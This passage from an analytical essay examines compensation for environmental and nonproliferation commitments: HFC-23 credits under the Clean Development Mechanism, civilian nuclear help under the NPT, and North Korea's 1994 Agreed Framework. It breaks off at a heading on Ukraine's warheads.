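Governments had agreed on the CDM in 1997, so factory owners could anticipate the baseline years. Wara found that output at participating factories grew by 50 per cent over 2002–2004, compared with the 33 per cent analysts had forecast for the industry. He could not tell whether the owners were responding to demand for refrigerant or to the prospect of credits.

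Better evidence came from the factories' own monitoring reports. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider (2011) compared periods when factories could and could not earn credits, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not. The campaign group CDM Watch had published a similar analysis when it asked the Board to tighten the rules of the crediting method, AM0001. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) covers 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports.

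Two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, reached their output cap early and then could earn no credits for a whole reporting period. Both ran at much lower waste rates in that period. The Chinese one, at Changshu, averaged 1.1 per cent over five months, compared with a lowest annual rate of 1.64 per cent in the baseline years. For a factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, the difference is 54 tonnes of waste gas, or about 630,000 credits. Eleven other factories kept their waste rates at or just above the highest rate that would earn credits, though most factories' rates had varied much more before the scheme.

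HCFC-22 output also followed the crediting rules. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its cap, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of its next crediting year. In its *Note on AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel, which advises the Board on technical matters, counted twelve factories that stopped at the cap. A lack of customers would not explain why so many stopped at exactly the output that the CDM would credit. In 2008 the price of HCFC-22 in China fell by almost half while raw materials became more expensive, and two factories said they could not make a profit at that price. One would expect such a low price if credits were paying for part of the output.

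Russia had its own emissions limit under the protocol, so its projects came under a separate scheme, Joint Implementation, in which a host government could approve credits with little outside supervision. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three projects there that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 the projects dropped the safeguards from their documents and raised their production of waste gas to record levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* identifies one of the sites as the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region. According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud, but the increase came as soon as extra waste could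 earn credits.

The Russian government had little reason to object. It had to give up one emission allowance for each credit it issued, but it had a large surplus of allowances, known as "hot air". *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimates that about three-quarters of all the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Their use may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

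### The case for the projects

Project owners had defended their waste rates from the beginning. When the chemical company DuPont asked the Board to credit only the best rate in the industry, the 1.3 per cent that it achieved at its American plant, the owners replied that their factories could not be expected to match it. The Changshu factory later had a lower waste rate than DuPont's plant for five months.

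The CDM Methodologies Panel pointed out that waste rates also vary for innocent reasons, such as how hard a factory is running and the age of its catalyst. This does not explain Changshu's low rate, because its output was normal at the time. Making HFC-23 uses up fluorine, so a factory without credits would want to make as little as possible, which suggests that factories would have cut their waste rates if they had not been earning credits. The World Bank, which had bought some of the credits, also defended the rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) accused it of dismissing the evidence of abuse.

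The most serious defence came later, from Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. They found that some credits issued to 12 factories in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 represented no real reduction, but that factories making more refrigerant than their caps allowed often destroyed the extra waste without receiving credits for it. They concluded that the two amounts were probably almost equal, so the projects had little net effect on world emissions.

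That is the most one could expect from a scheme in which each credit lets the buyer emit another tonne. But the result depends on an estimate of how much waste the factories would have made without credits, which nobody could observe. It also doesn't take the price into account. By July 2015 the CDM had issued 540 million HFC-23 credits, about a third of its total, and buyers had paid many times what it cost to destroy the gas.

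### After the payments stopped

The Executive Board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to CDM Watch (2011). The campaigners had proposed a waste rate of 0.2 per cent, low enough that a factory would still profit from burning the gas but would gain little from making more refrigerant. The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the Board, recommended 1 per cent in *Approaches for AM0001*, or 1.2 per cent for a factory that also destroyed the gas from production lines outside the scheme. At 1 per cent, a tonne of HCFC-22 would earn 117 credits instead of 351. Credits sold for about $7 in late 2011, so 117 credits would still have been worth about $820, many times the cost of destruction. Factories that had chosen a single ten-year crediting period would have kept their old rate.

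The European Union, whose carbon market was the main outlet for the credits, adopted a regulation in June 2011 that barred them starting in 2013. China then threatened to release huge amounts of HFC-23, according to the trade news site Cooling Post.

Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated world emissions from air measurements at five remote stations. By their estimate, emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 tonnes in 2009, as the CDM projects got under way and rich countries cut their own emissions. Emissions then rose to 14,500 tonnes in 2014, the year credited destruction ended. From the end of 2013 until October 2016, Indian factories could legally release all their HFC-23.

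Emissions rose less than they might have. Stanley and colleagues would have expected emissions of about 20,800 tonnes in 2014 if developing countries had destroyed no HFC-23, and about 11,800 tonnes if destruction had continued at its CDM peak. The measured figure lies between the two, so they infer that owners switched off some but not all of their incinerators. However, the comparison depends on the waste rates they assumed, and factories may have let their waste rates fall once extra waste earned nothing.

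China and India then promised to deal with the gas themselves. China reported destroying 45 per cent of its HFC-23 in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017, and in October 2016 India ordered its producers to burn theirs. If all of this had happened, world emissions would have fallen to about 2,400 tonnes by 2017. The measurements imply emissions of nearly 15,000 tonnes that year and 15,900 in 2018, the highest on record. Over three years the unexplained emissions were equivalent to 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Spain emits in a year. Either much of the reported destruction did not take place, or factories were making large amounts of HCFC-22 without reporting it. Global measurements cannot show which, but even if India had made none of its promised cuts, that would not account for the whole gap.

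Since January 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable (*Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*, an industry briefing). The Montreal Protocol's members have since adopted another decision on emissions of the gas, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked*.

### Paying for the threat

Destroying its waste HFC-23 cost a factory about €0.25 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, the expense of running an incinerator. The price it received for each one-tonne credit depended on the price of European emission permits, which buyers would otherwise have had to purchase. At €10 a credit, the remaining €9.75 rewarded the factory for being able to release the gas, and the factory could increase that reward by making more gas.

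Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, uses a simple game to show that a better baseline might not have solved the problem. Suppose an owner can earn 8 from making HCFC-22 without credits, 12 with them, and 10 from another business. The new production would release 100 tonnes untreated, or 10 tonnes with an incinerator. The Board knows all this and announces that it will not issue credits. The owner starts production anyway, expecting that once the gas exists, the Board will issue credits rather than let 100 tonnes be released. Calel concludes that a threat to withhold credits is not credible, and that repeating the game does not help.

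The model leaves out the buyers, who can use the 90 credits to emit 90 tonnes more. If the Board counts those emissions, it gains nothing by giving in. In practice, the Board refused to credit new factories, although China argued for including them. Companies built them anyway. By 2009, production lines that could not earn credits made 288,000 of the developing world's 558,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. The CDM Methodologies Panel estimated that waste from these lines could reach 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

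Wara and Calel suggested paying through a fund like the Montreal Protocol's. *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, proposed paying the actual cost of controlling the gas at every factory. By Wara's figures, an incinerator for a factory with 200 tonnes of waste gas a year costs €3 million to build and €200,000 a year to run, or €5 million over ten years before interest. Over the same period, the factory's credits would have cost buyers €234 million at €10 each. If the factory made 10% more waste gas, its credits would bring in another €2.3 million a year, but a grant based on the cost of the incinerator would stay about the same, so the owner would not profit from the extra waste.

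One advantage of payment by the tonne was that most factories in the scheme destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of their waste gas, because any that escaped earned nothing. By contrast, an owner who has already received a grant saves money by turning the incinerator off. A fund could guard against this by tying payments for running costs to results.

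## Peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. This compensation can therefore make it easier for a country to break its promise to give up nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol's fund, which paid factories to switch to safer chemicals, did not create a similar danger.

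### The exchange in the treaty

The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, which it divides into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, did not have to give up their nuclear weapons, but Article I forbids them to help anyone else get such weapons. In Article II, the other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to make sure civilian nuclear material does not end up in bombs.

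In return for non-nuclear states forgoing nuclear weapons, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. The eight non-aligned countries at the talks had wanted tangible steps towards disarmament, and India's delegate compared the nuclear powers to a drunkard emperor who banned drinking (Weiss 2010, *India and the NPT*). The United States, its allies and Russia have since cut their deployed weapons from more than 75,000 to fewer than 10,000, though thousands more were in storage (Sokolski 2010, *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). Most of the cuts came with the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to credit them to Article VI.

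A country that renounces nuclear weapons mainly gives up security and standing, which nobody tried to value in money. Most countries had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing. West Germany, Italy and Japan could have built one, and each had politicians who wanted to keep the option open. Cheap electricity or better cancer treatment would hardly compensate a government that believed it needed the bomb to survive.

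The treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear explosions turned out to be worthless. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosives, and Article V promised to share this service with countries that had renounced nuclear explosives of their own. But cleaning up the radioactive debris would have made the method more expensive than conventional explosives, and Sokolski reports that no country ever applied for the service.

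### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

The offer of peaceful nuclear technology predates the treaty. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international bank, which a new agency would manage for peaceful uses. His advisers had warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to deliver a knockout blow, and Weiss writes that Eisenhower was reluctant to alarm the public without offering a solution. The programme, which became known as Atoms for Peace, also had a commercial motive, as many American officials and companies expected it to give the United States a dominant position in a future world market for reactors.

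Countries only had to promise to use what they received peacefully to take part in Atoms for Peace, and did not have to renounce nuclear weapons. The United States signed its first agreements with Turkey and Israel, sold research reactors and trained foreign scientists. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, French scientists explained how to extract plutonium. The United States then agreed to sell India 10 tonnes of heavy water, without any inspections, for a reactor supplied by Canada. By the time negotiators drafted the NPT, countries could already get much of what it offered without joining a treaty.

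The uranium bank achieved little because the Soviet Union never meant to contribute much. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, to both promote and inspect nuclear technology. Its technical cooperation programme supplies equipment, training and expert advice. Only 31 countries have nuclear power, so for most recipients other uses matter more, such as radiotherapy for cancer or releasing sterilised male insects to suppress pests.

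*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the IAEA spent $2.5 million on this assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Most of the increase reflects higher prices, larger populations and more member countries, but Goodman calculates that spending is still about 50 per cent above what these would explain. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, whose members are mostly small, rich countries, counted 146 participating countries, 35 of them among the least developed. The 2024 spending averages about $1.1 million per participating country. The total is roughly half the yearly budget of the Montreal Protocol's fund in 2024–2026.

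Some of this money does reward NPT membership, since donors have financed extra projects for the treaty's parties. The United States and Japan helped to start a fund for such projects at the parties' five-yearly review conference in 2010. But the ordinary programme is open to any IAEA member, and Pakistan has benefited from it for decades without ever joining the NPT.

Most nuclear cooperation takes place outside the IAEA, through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. This trade helped nuclear power spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30 today. The buyer normally pays for the reactor and its fuel, so the supplier's government provides only permission to buy. Granting that permission costs the government nothing, and it can withdraw the permission later.

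### Payment or reservation of rights

The first paragraph of Article IV preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that they respect Articles I and II. The second commits all parties to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to do so must also help develop peaceful uses further, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

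Many people see this provision as compensation. The Acronym Institute (1998), a disarmament research group, described one of the treaty's two bargains as help with nuclear energy in exchange for forgoing nuclear weapons. Weiss also describes the provision as a bargain and calls it critical to winning over the countries without weapons.

Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, replies that the treaty did not grant the right to nuclear energy. States already had that right, and Article IV only confirms that they kept it when they renounced weapons. During the negotiations, several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel technology and obligations to supply fuel, but none succeeded. The United States made clear that the promised exchange would not override its export laws or compel suppliers to provide anything. In *NPT Article IV*, a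 speech for the United States at that year's review conference, Ford (2005) argued that the words "fullest possible" allow for limits on cooperation.

Goodman is surely correct about the first paragraph of Article IV, because a right that countries already had cannot be compensation. The second paragraph does contain a promise, but it is much vaguer than the one developing countries later won under the Montreal Protocol. Article IV has no list of costs to cover and no committee to decide claims. A country that thinks it has received too little can complain at a review conference, but nobody can work out what it was owed.

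The most bitter disputes concern enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to a few per cent for most reactors and around 90 per cent for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. A country that can do either is close to having the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part to get.

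The treaty mentions neither activity. William Foster, who led the American delegation, testified to the Senate that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards, as Weiss explains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. West Germany was sceptical of the negotiations and wanted to be able to continue a nuclear programme just short of weapons. The freedom to enrich thus helped make the treaty acceptable to a country whose restraint both superpowers badly wanted.

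Sokolski argues that the right covers only activities that inspectors can effectively safeguard, which he says excludes making nuclear fuel. A country could divert material from a fuel plant and build a bomb before anyone could stop it, and he says the IAEA loses track of many bombs' worth of material every year even at declared plants. This technical concern is serious, but he acknowledges that most governments, including the American one, read the article differently. Countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil accept the treaty on the understanding that they may make fuel, and taking that right away would reopen the bargain without offering them anything new.

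In 2004, President George W. Bush offered reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already concluded that these technologies were expensive and unnecessary, so most of them would only have had to promise what they were already doing. Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina were among the countries that refused to give up the right to the technologies. Fuel was already for sale on the world market, so the offer added little more than insurance. In return, countries would have accepted a permanent division between those allowed to enrich and reprocess and those not, in addition to the existing one between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

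### Did the offer bring countries in?

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that treaty members did not, on average, receive more civilian nuclear technology than non-members, although one would expect them to if the technology was compensation for joining. Membership either had no effect on whether a country received the technology or even made it less likely to sign a cooperation agreement with a supplier. The historian Dane Swango studied the diplomatic record of the negotiations and found no common understanding that countries were trading promises about weapons for nuclear help.

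O'Mahoney (2020), by contrast, concludes in *The smiling Buddha effect* that a fear of losing nuclear supplies led Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify the NPT after it had taken effect. The evidence comes from declassified telegrams and minutes. All three countries had signed the treaty but not ratified it when India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. India described the device as peaceful, and its plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water. The test strengthened the politicians in Italy and Japan who wanted to keep a nuclear option, yet all three countries ratified within about two years.

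Before India's test, the United States had not pressed any country to ratify the treaty. President Nixon ordered his government not to in 1969, and in 1972 he told the Japanese prime minister that Japan might take its time and "keep any potential enemy concerned". The test changed American policy within months. Canada, whose reactor had made the plutonium for the test, went further and decided to make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified the treaty.

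Italy was short of energy after the oil embargo of 1973 and planned a large expansion of nuclear power. American officials suggested that fuel supplies and export credits for the new reactors might depend on Italy ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). When Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada visited Rome in March 1975, he promised only to consider Italy's request for uranium seriously once it had ratified. Italian officials tried to keep their supplies without joining the treaty by asking for an exception to a safeguards agreement that applied only to NPT members, but the other countries refused. Italy ratified in May 1975, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, privately explained that the countries selling it uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

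The documents show that Canada pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty before the US Congress did, though Congress has usually been given credit for the ratification. In January 1975 Canada's foreign minister wrote to Seoul that Canada would sell a power reactor only if South Korea ratified, and Korean ministers agreed later that month to recommend ratification. By 26 February a Canadian diplomat had learned in confidence that President Park had decided to ratify. About ten days later, in March, a US senator introduced a resolution to hold up a reactor loan.

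Japan took longer to ratify, partly because the United States was sending contradictory signals. Opponents of the treaty in Tokyo had heard about Nixon's advice. They also pointed out that the United States was offering reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, so membership did not seem necessary to get supplies. The United States then put stricter conditions on those two deals, and Henry Kissinger, who had passed on Nixon's advice, told Japan he now wanted it to ratify. The main exporting countries began meeting to coordinate their controls, which convinced Japanese industry that its future supplies depended on the treaty. Japan ratified in June 1976.

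O'Mahoney suggests that these cases explain Fuhrmann's result. Suppliers never had to cut off Italy, Japan or South Korea, because the threat was enough. Comparing members with outsiders does not reveal the threat's effect, since the countries that most feared losing their supplies had already joined. The cases are also better evidence for the threat of exclusion than for compensation as a reason to join. Italy and Japan were already buying fuel and equipment, and they joined when it looked as if staying out would end the trade.

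Other political scientists give more weight to security and the superpowers. Daniel Verdier argues that the treaty's bargain was enough for some countries, while others needed extra compensation or specific threats from the United States and the Soviet Union. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman likewise describe the two superpowers working together to bring countries into the treaty. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar look at each country's neighbours and alliances as well as its energy needs. These accounts fit some important cases better. The West German and Dutch parliaments, for example, approved ratification before the Indian test, so the threats that followed it cannot explain their votes.

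The South Korean case supports both views, because the prospect of Canadian reactors led the country to ratify the treaty, but ratifying did not end its secret weapons programme. President Park had begun to move towards a bomb in 1970 because he doubted that American troops would stay in the region, and work continued until December 1976, well over a year after ratification. The programme ended because the United States, his main ally, had threatened him and because it was making little progress.

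The three countries also had unusually large nuclear plans and depended on foreign suppliers. Suppliers could not have put the same pressure on poor countries with no reactors, and most of those countries had little reason to stay out of the treaty anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept restrictions on their supplies, and they never joined.

### Does civilian help spread weapons?

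India's programme shows how nuclear assistance offered as compensation can help a country develop weapons. More than a thousand Indian scientists took part in American nuclear energy research between 1955 and 1974, and an American company helped design the plant at Trombay that separated plutonium from used fuel. Homi Sethna, one of the chief architects of the weapons programme, later called the first cooperation agreement the "bedrock" of India's nuclear programme. Weiss concludes that Atoms for Peace surely hastened India's bomb. India might still have built one without this help, since its leading nuclear scientist had probably been interested in weapons from the start.

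*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether this was a general pattern. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and used statistical models to compare countries that had received more and less help, allowing for differences such as industrial capacity and security threats. Countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb. The risk was greatest for countries that were also in military disputes. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and trains the people to run it, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one.

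*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examines whether the IAEA's own assistance is linked to nuclear weapons programmes. It separates projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing and handling used fuel, from the rest of the technical cooperation programme. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to be working on weapons. This is reassuring about radiotherapy and insect control, which make up much of the programme, but worrying about the projects that a government planning its own nuclear industry would value most.

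Neither result proves that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training first, so the intention may come before the help. Statistical controls can account for known rivalries but not for secret plans. Only about twenty countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few of them can change the result. Another political scientist, Matthew Kroenig, argues in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that the main danger comes from a much narrower class of help, such as weapon designs and plants for enrichment or reprocessing.

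The strongest reply came from Nicholas Miller in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with power reactors, whether operating or under construction, were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons than countries without them. He accepts that a power programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also has political effects that restrain the country. Foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies watch a country with reactors more closely, so they are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. Sanctions also do it more harm, because it needs foreign fuel and parts to generate electricity. Italy and Japan gave in to supplier pressure for this reason.

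Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things. A nuclear power station makes a country's power supply depend on foreigners, whereas a cooperation agreement may lead to a small research reactor and some training, which give the country useful knowledge without that dependence. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all had nuclear weapons before they had nuclear power stations, and Israel has never had a nuclear power station.

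Help can raise the risk of proliferation even if few recipients build weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without help has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, and that help triples this to 0.6 per cent. Over 25 years, the chance rises from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. About six in seven recipients would still not start a programme in that time, but a supplier that helps a hundred countries should expect about nine more programmes than if it had helped none.

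The safety that inspections add depends on what inspectors are allowed to see. In Iraq before the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors asked about some buildings next to a reactor they were inspecting, and the Iraqis told them the buildings were for non-nuclear research. The IAEA had no right to enter without evidence. According to Weiss, the buildings contained a laboratory for work on separating plutonium, and Iraq also did such work on a used fuel assembly that the agency had exempted from checks. The IAEA has since gained wider powers, though mostly in countries that agree to them.

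The safest parts of the offer are therefore medicine, agriculture, and power stations that run on imported fuel. Fuel-making plants are the most dangerous, because they give a country bomb material and free it from the foreign suppliers whose pressure would otherwise restrain it.

### Supplier controls and India's exemption

After the Indian test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common rules for nuclear exports. The rules go further than the treaty requires, covering equipment that has both nuclear and ordinary uses, and they are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing. Since 1992 they have also required any buyer that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, which in practice excluded India, Pakistan and Israel.

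Developing countries complain that these controls violate Article IV. They accept that the treaty requires safeguards on exports, but argue that it does not distinguish "sensitive" technology from the rest. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties makes this case before each review conference, for example in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019). Suppliers answer that controls make cooperation easier, because exporters will sell more to customers they trust. Goodman sees little empirical evidence that the controls have infringed anyone's rights, and points to the steady growth in nuclear assistance and trade.

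Growth in the total does not resolve the complaints, because the countries making them want particular technologies that suppliers refuse to sell. These countries also object to how the rules were made. After they gave up weapons under the treaty, a smaller group of exporters tightened the terms of supply without needing their consent. The parties lost their main source of leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely instead of for a fixed period. A member can still leave on three months' notice, but it would then have to deal with the suppliers as a non-member.

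In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule on inspections, at the request of the United States. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and did not join the NPT, but it could now buy foreign reactors and uranium, which had been the main material benefit of membership.

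The exemption's defenders could say that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors, and that India was never going to disarm. Staying out of the treaty had also lost India most of its nuclear trade for over thirty years, which Weiss says significantly slowed its nuclear power programme and hurt other high-technology industries. But he thinks the American deal with India arguably "exploded at least a part" of the treaty's philosophical foundation. Members had given up weapons and accepted inspections everywhere, and India now had access to the same market without doing either.

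Sokolski reports that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then called for similar treatment. None of them has received it, probably because none is as valuable a market or strategic partner to suppliers as India. The threat of exclusion is still credible against smaller countries as long as the suppliers act together, which they have not always done. China has kept selling power reactors to Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004.

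### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time running could not agree on a final document. Peaceful uses were one of the less divisive subjects. China's ambassador, Shen (2026), told the committee on peaceful uses that peaceful use was an inalienable right. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft still had a section on peaceful uses. The draft also kept general language on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities, but no longer mentioned the IAEA's safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station, which Russia had seized.

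The 2026 NPT Review Conference broke down over a paragraph on safeguards violations, which included a line that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the United States insisted on criticising Iran's record and Iran would not accept this. Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked its nuclear facilities, and it objected when the drafters removed language about the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, chose not to put the draft to a decision. The United States then proposed adopting only the part about improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

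*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. However, Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. Successive revisions had removed both criticism of countries that are expanding their arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, afterwards warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the treaty if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

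## Deals with single countries over nuclear weapons

The NPT offers the same terms to every country that renounces nuclear weapons. Those terms were not enough for a few countries, so other governments bargained with them one at a time. In 1994 North Korea agreed to stop making plutonium in return for reactors and oil. That year Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money and promises about its security. North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Ukraine received most of the payments as agreed, but Russia has since invaded it.

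### North Korea's plutonium freeze

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A year later it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, after an 18-month crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

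North Korea shut down the reactor, stopped building two much larger ones and closed the plant that extracted plutonium. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, and American technicians helped seal the fuel rods in canisters. North Korea also promised to remain in the NPT and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced uranium enrichment.

In return, North Korea was to get two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by 2003. Plutonium from this type of reactor is harder to use in weapons, and North Korea would have had to import the fuel. Until the first reactor was running, it would also receive heavy fuel oil, 150,000 tonnes in the first year and 500,000 tonnes a year after that, according to NTI, an American research group. The United States promised to give assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against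 North Korea, and said it would move towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

Under the agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, the oil was meant to "offset the energy foregone" because of the freeze. Half a million tonnes of oil, burned in an ordinary power station, yields about as much electricity as a 210-megawatt plant running all year. The three frozen reactors had a planned capacity of 255 megawatts, so the oil roughly matched what they would have generated, allowing for stoppages. But only the smallest, at 5 megawatts, had ever run, so the oil replaced North Korea's planned output rather than its actual output. The new reactors would have had nearly eight times the capacity of the frozen ones, and most of that extra power was compensation for giving up a way to make nuclear weapons.

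South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the cost. They and the United States set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build the reactors for an estimated $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to cover 70 per cent and Japan about $1 billion. North Korea was to repay the cost over 20 years without interest. KEDO chose a South Korean design, which North Korea resisted for months. The United States paid mainly for oil and spent about $400 million in all.

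The negotiators arranged the steps so that neither side had to give up its main asset first. The freeze began at once and the oil soon followed. North Korea did not have to let inspectors investigate its earlier plutonium production until much of the first new reactor had been built, and it could keep the old reactors standing until both new ones were finished. This protected North Korea against default, but the United States could get nothing permanent until the new reactors, the slowest part of the compensation, were finished.

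### How the Agreed Framework collapsed

The reactors soon fell behind schedule. President Clinton had made the deal as an executive agreement, without a vote in Congress, but he needed Congress to pay for the oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and oil shipments often came late. North Korea also caused delays by landing commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996 and firing a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. KEDO did not pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002, and by then nobody expected a working reactor before about 2008.

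In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told North Korean officials that the United States knew they had a secret uranium enrichment programme. The Americans reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

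The American account is that North Korea cheated. It had bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, breaking its promise about the 1992 declaration. *Agreed Framework*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department until 2000, as saying that the US government had known of this cheating since 1998. The suspicion was well founded, since North Korea showed visitors a large enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, although American intelligence agencies were unsure how far the programme had got by 2002.

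North Korea says the United States had already failed to keep its promises. The reactors were at least five years late, and the United States did not lift most of its trade sanctions until 2000, although it had promised to start reducing them within three months. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", which was hard to reconcile with the promised assurances.

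Both accounts are largely true. A government that doubted it would ever get the reactors had a reason to start a second route to the bomb, but so did one that had always meant to take the oil and cheat. Wit's date doesn't show which motive North Korea had, because the reactors were already late by 1998. The decision to stop the oil is easier to judge. In 2002 North Korea was probably years away from making a useful amount of enriched uranium, whereas it could extract plutonium from the stored rods within months. By ending the whole bargain because of enrichment, the United States also gave up the freeze on plutonium, which was still working.

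The freeze had prevented a great deal of plutonium production. For eight years North Korea left the 8,000 rods alone and did not run the small reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for about one more bomb each year. Stopping construction of the larger reactors mattered more. The CIA estimated in 2002 that they would produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year once finished, enough for more than 30 bombs at 8 kilograms each. They deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never completed them, so they produced no plutonium even after the payments ended.

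### Ukraine's warheads

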